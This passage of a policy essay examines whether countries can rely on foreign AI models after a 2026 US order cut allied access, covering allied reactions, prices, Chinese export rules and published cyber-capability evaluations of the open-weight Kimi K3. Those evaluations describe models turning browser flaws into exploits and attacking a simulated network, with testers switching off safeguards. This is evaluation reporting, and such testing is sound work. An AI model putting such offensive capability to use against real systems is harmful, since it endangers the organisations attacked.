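The comparison between Galileo and GPS explains why governments reacted so strongly to an order that lasted less than three weeks. Europe built Galileo even though it had never lost GPS altogether, and in June 2026 allied users did lose the models. Galileo also suggests that a backup doesn't have to replace the original. Most new phones use several satellite systems at once, so losing one makes little difference to the user.

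But Galileo was much easier to build than a leading AI developer would be. It began offering services in 2016, after more than a decade of work, and was still useful because accurate positioning doesn't go out of date. A European model that took ten years to match Fable 5 would be worth very little by then. Europe would have to keep paying to catch up, and the price of each attempt has been rising.

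### Warnings from allies and exporters

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, responded within two days of the order. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he said, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might be switched off overnight. The European Union had launched an initiative to reduce its dependence on foreign technology earlier that month, so the order strengthened a policy it had begun for other reasons.

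American exporters were worried too. In July 2025 President Trump had created a programme to sell allies complete packages of American chips, software and models. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said the order showed that the strategy behind the programme was "no longer relevant to decision makers". An industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* expected foreign customers to find it harder to commit to American AI. But the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer thought the order might be a one-off. The White House said it was balancing innovation against national security.

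The Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, argued in July that ad hoc controls could help China. Drawing on its analysis, Woodward and Rogoyski write that restricting a model by a letter that gives no explanation creates the greatest possible uncertainty and pushes users towards rival suppliers. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* also said some countries might turn to Chinese products. CEPA, a think tank concerned with transatlantic relations, said European and Asian customers were already looking elsewhere.

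### Why customers may stay anyway

The opposing view is that customers complain but stay because the American models are better. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese models would be an attractive backup for some purposes, but that no other country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chip production to make the administration reconsider.

Governments' later actions support Leicht's view. The EU's cybersecurity agency still accepted Anthropic's offer of Mythos, and British ministers lobbied to get their early access back. Chinese users have some of the best substitutes at home, yet many still buy Claude through unofficial resellers. Fortune reported that a million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) cost $50 from Fable 5 and $3.48 from a Chinese substitute, DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Anyone who chose Fable presumably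 thought its better quality was worth paying about fourteen times as much.

Countries may not need the strongest foreign models for much ordinary work. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that reviewing code, sorting security logs and deciding which software to patch first don't require the strongest model. A hospital that uses AI to book appointments could probably change suppliers without its patients noticing. A team looking for unknown flaws before attackers find them has much more to lose from such a change. The home state's power over foreign users is therefore greatest in cyber defence, where its controls are also most likely to apply.

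### Testing Kimi K3

Once an open-weight model is released, Kenya's government can run it on its own machines, remove the safeguards and test it against Kenyan hospital software for as long as it likes, without an agreement with the developer or China. If the government finds a weakness, it can add a filter to its own copies, which the customer of a hosted model can't do. But neither Kenya nor China can recall anyone else's copy.

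The most detailed public example is AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published in July 2026, a few days before Moonshot was due to release the model's weights. The British and American testers used two main tests.

For the first, ExploitBench, they gave Kimi K3 a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. The model had to turn each flaw into a working attack, with credit for partial progress. It scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model until then. It did not achieve the most serious outcome, running an attacker's own code on the target, on any task. The strongest closed models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

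The second test was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it. The testers gave each model a way into the network and let it work alone. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading US models averaged step 28.5. GLM-5.2 reached only step 11. The two most reliable closed models completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts, and Kimi K3 completed it in one.

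These results show a large gap, but one success in ten tries is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The network had no defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so a real company would be harder to attack. The gap may also be smaller for an ordinary criminal than in these tests, because the testers switched off the American models' safeguards, which customers normally can't do.

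TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence. The published assessment did not delay that release for long, if at all, and it created no duty for anyone.

### How far behind open models are now

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, measures how many months open models lag behind closed ones. The institute identified the closed model that each open model matched and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. A long run on the simulated network was also cheaper with the open models, at $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

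Open models may not keep catching up, even though the gap has shortened. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that it could not predict from its result whether open models would repeat those jumps. If no open model has matched Mythos Preview by early December, the best open models are already about eight months behind it.

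American policy also affects the alternatives to American models. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported on 26 November that new limits on Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres were delaying flagship models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.5. OpenAI and Anthropic had also made it harder for rivals to train on their models' answers. According to the report, the gap between American and Chinese models was likely to widen. If it does, export controls on chips will have strengthened a later order on American models, because foreign users will have less to switch to.

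Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls can't stop the spread of advanced AI. They may be right in the long run, but Woodward and Rogoyski point out that a restriction that eventually fails still "fails slowly". A delay of several months matters to a bank whose attackers already have the newer model.

### Whether China could restrict its own releases

An American order would not cut off a country that relies on Chinese open-weight models, but Beijing could limit its access to newer ones. According to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), China's commerce ministry discussed both open and closed models in meetings with developers in June and July. Two people familiar with the talks said that any limits might apply only to future models. In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed three tiers: a simple filing for basic open-source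 tools, security reviews for more advanced ones, and either a ban on public release or a restriction to domestic use for the most sensitive.

In July, President Xi Jinping called on countries to encourage open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi's next point in the same speech was about security and control, and concludes that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control.

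The export rules that China proposed in October would let officials restrict releases. Stan reports that they would cover a large model if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, if it had more than 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), or if it ranked among the ten most capable in the world. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so a successor of the same size would be covered. The "top ten" test would cover the models that a dependent country most wants as substitutes. The draft would also ban exports of large models trained on what China classes as "core data".

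The near-automatic licences for open-source models suggest that officials intend to let most releases through for now, and there is no known case of Beijing blocking an open release under these rules. Still, the requirement to register before each export gives officials advance notice, and the commerce ministry has said that it will adjust the list as technology develops. The Peterson Institute suggested that policy could become stricter if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese targets.

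Chinese developers have won customers abroad with low prices and open weights, and a sudden ban would damage their reputation much as the June order damaged Anthropic's. That is a commercial reason not to impose a ban, but American officials knew of the same risk when they issued their order.

The US government might also restrict the Chinese substitutes. In July 2026, after reports that the administration was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, an association of smaller technology companies wrote to officials to object. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a statement defending open weights, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Even a limit that applied only to American companies could affect users abroad, because many people download models from Hugging Face, an American company, or rent them from American cloud providers.

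Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the model weights they have lawfully obtained and keep enough chips at home to run them. Neither the US nor the Chinese government could switch off a copy of Kimi K3 in a Kenyan government data centre, but Kenya would still need one of them to allow the release of a better model.
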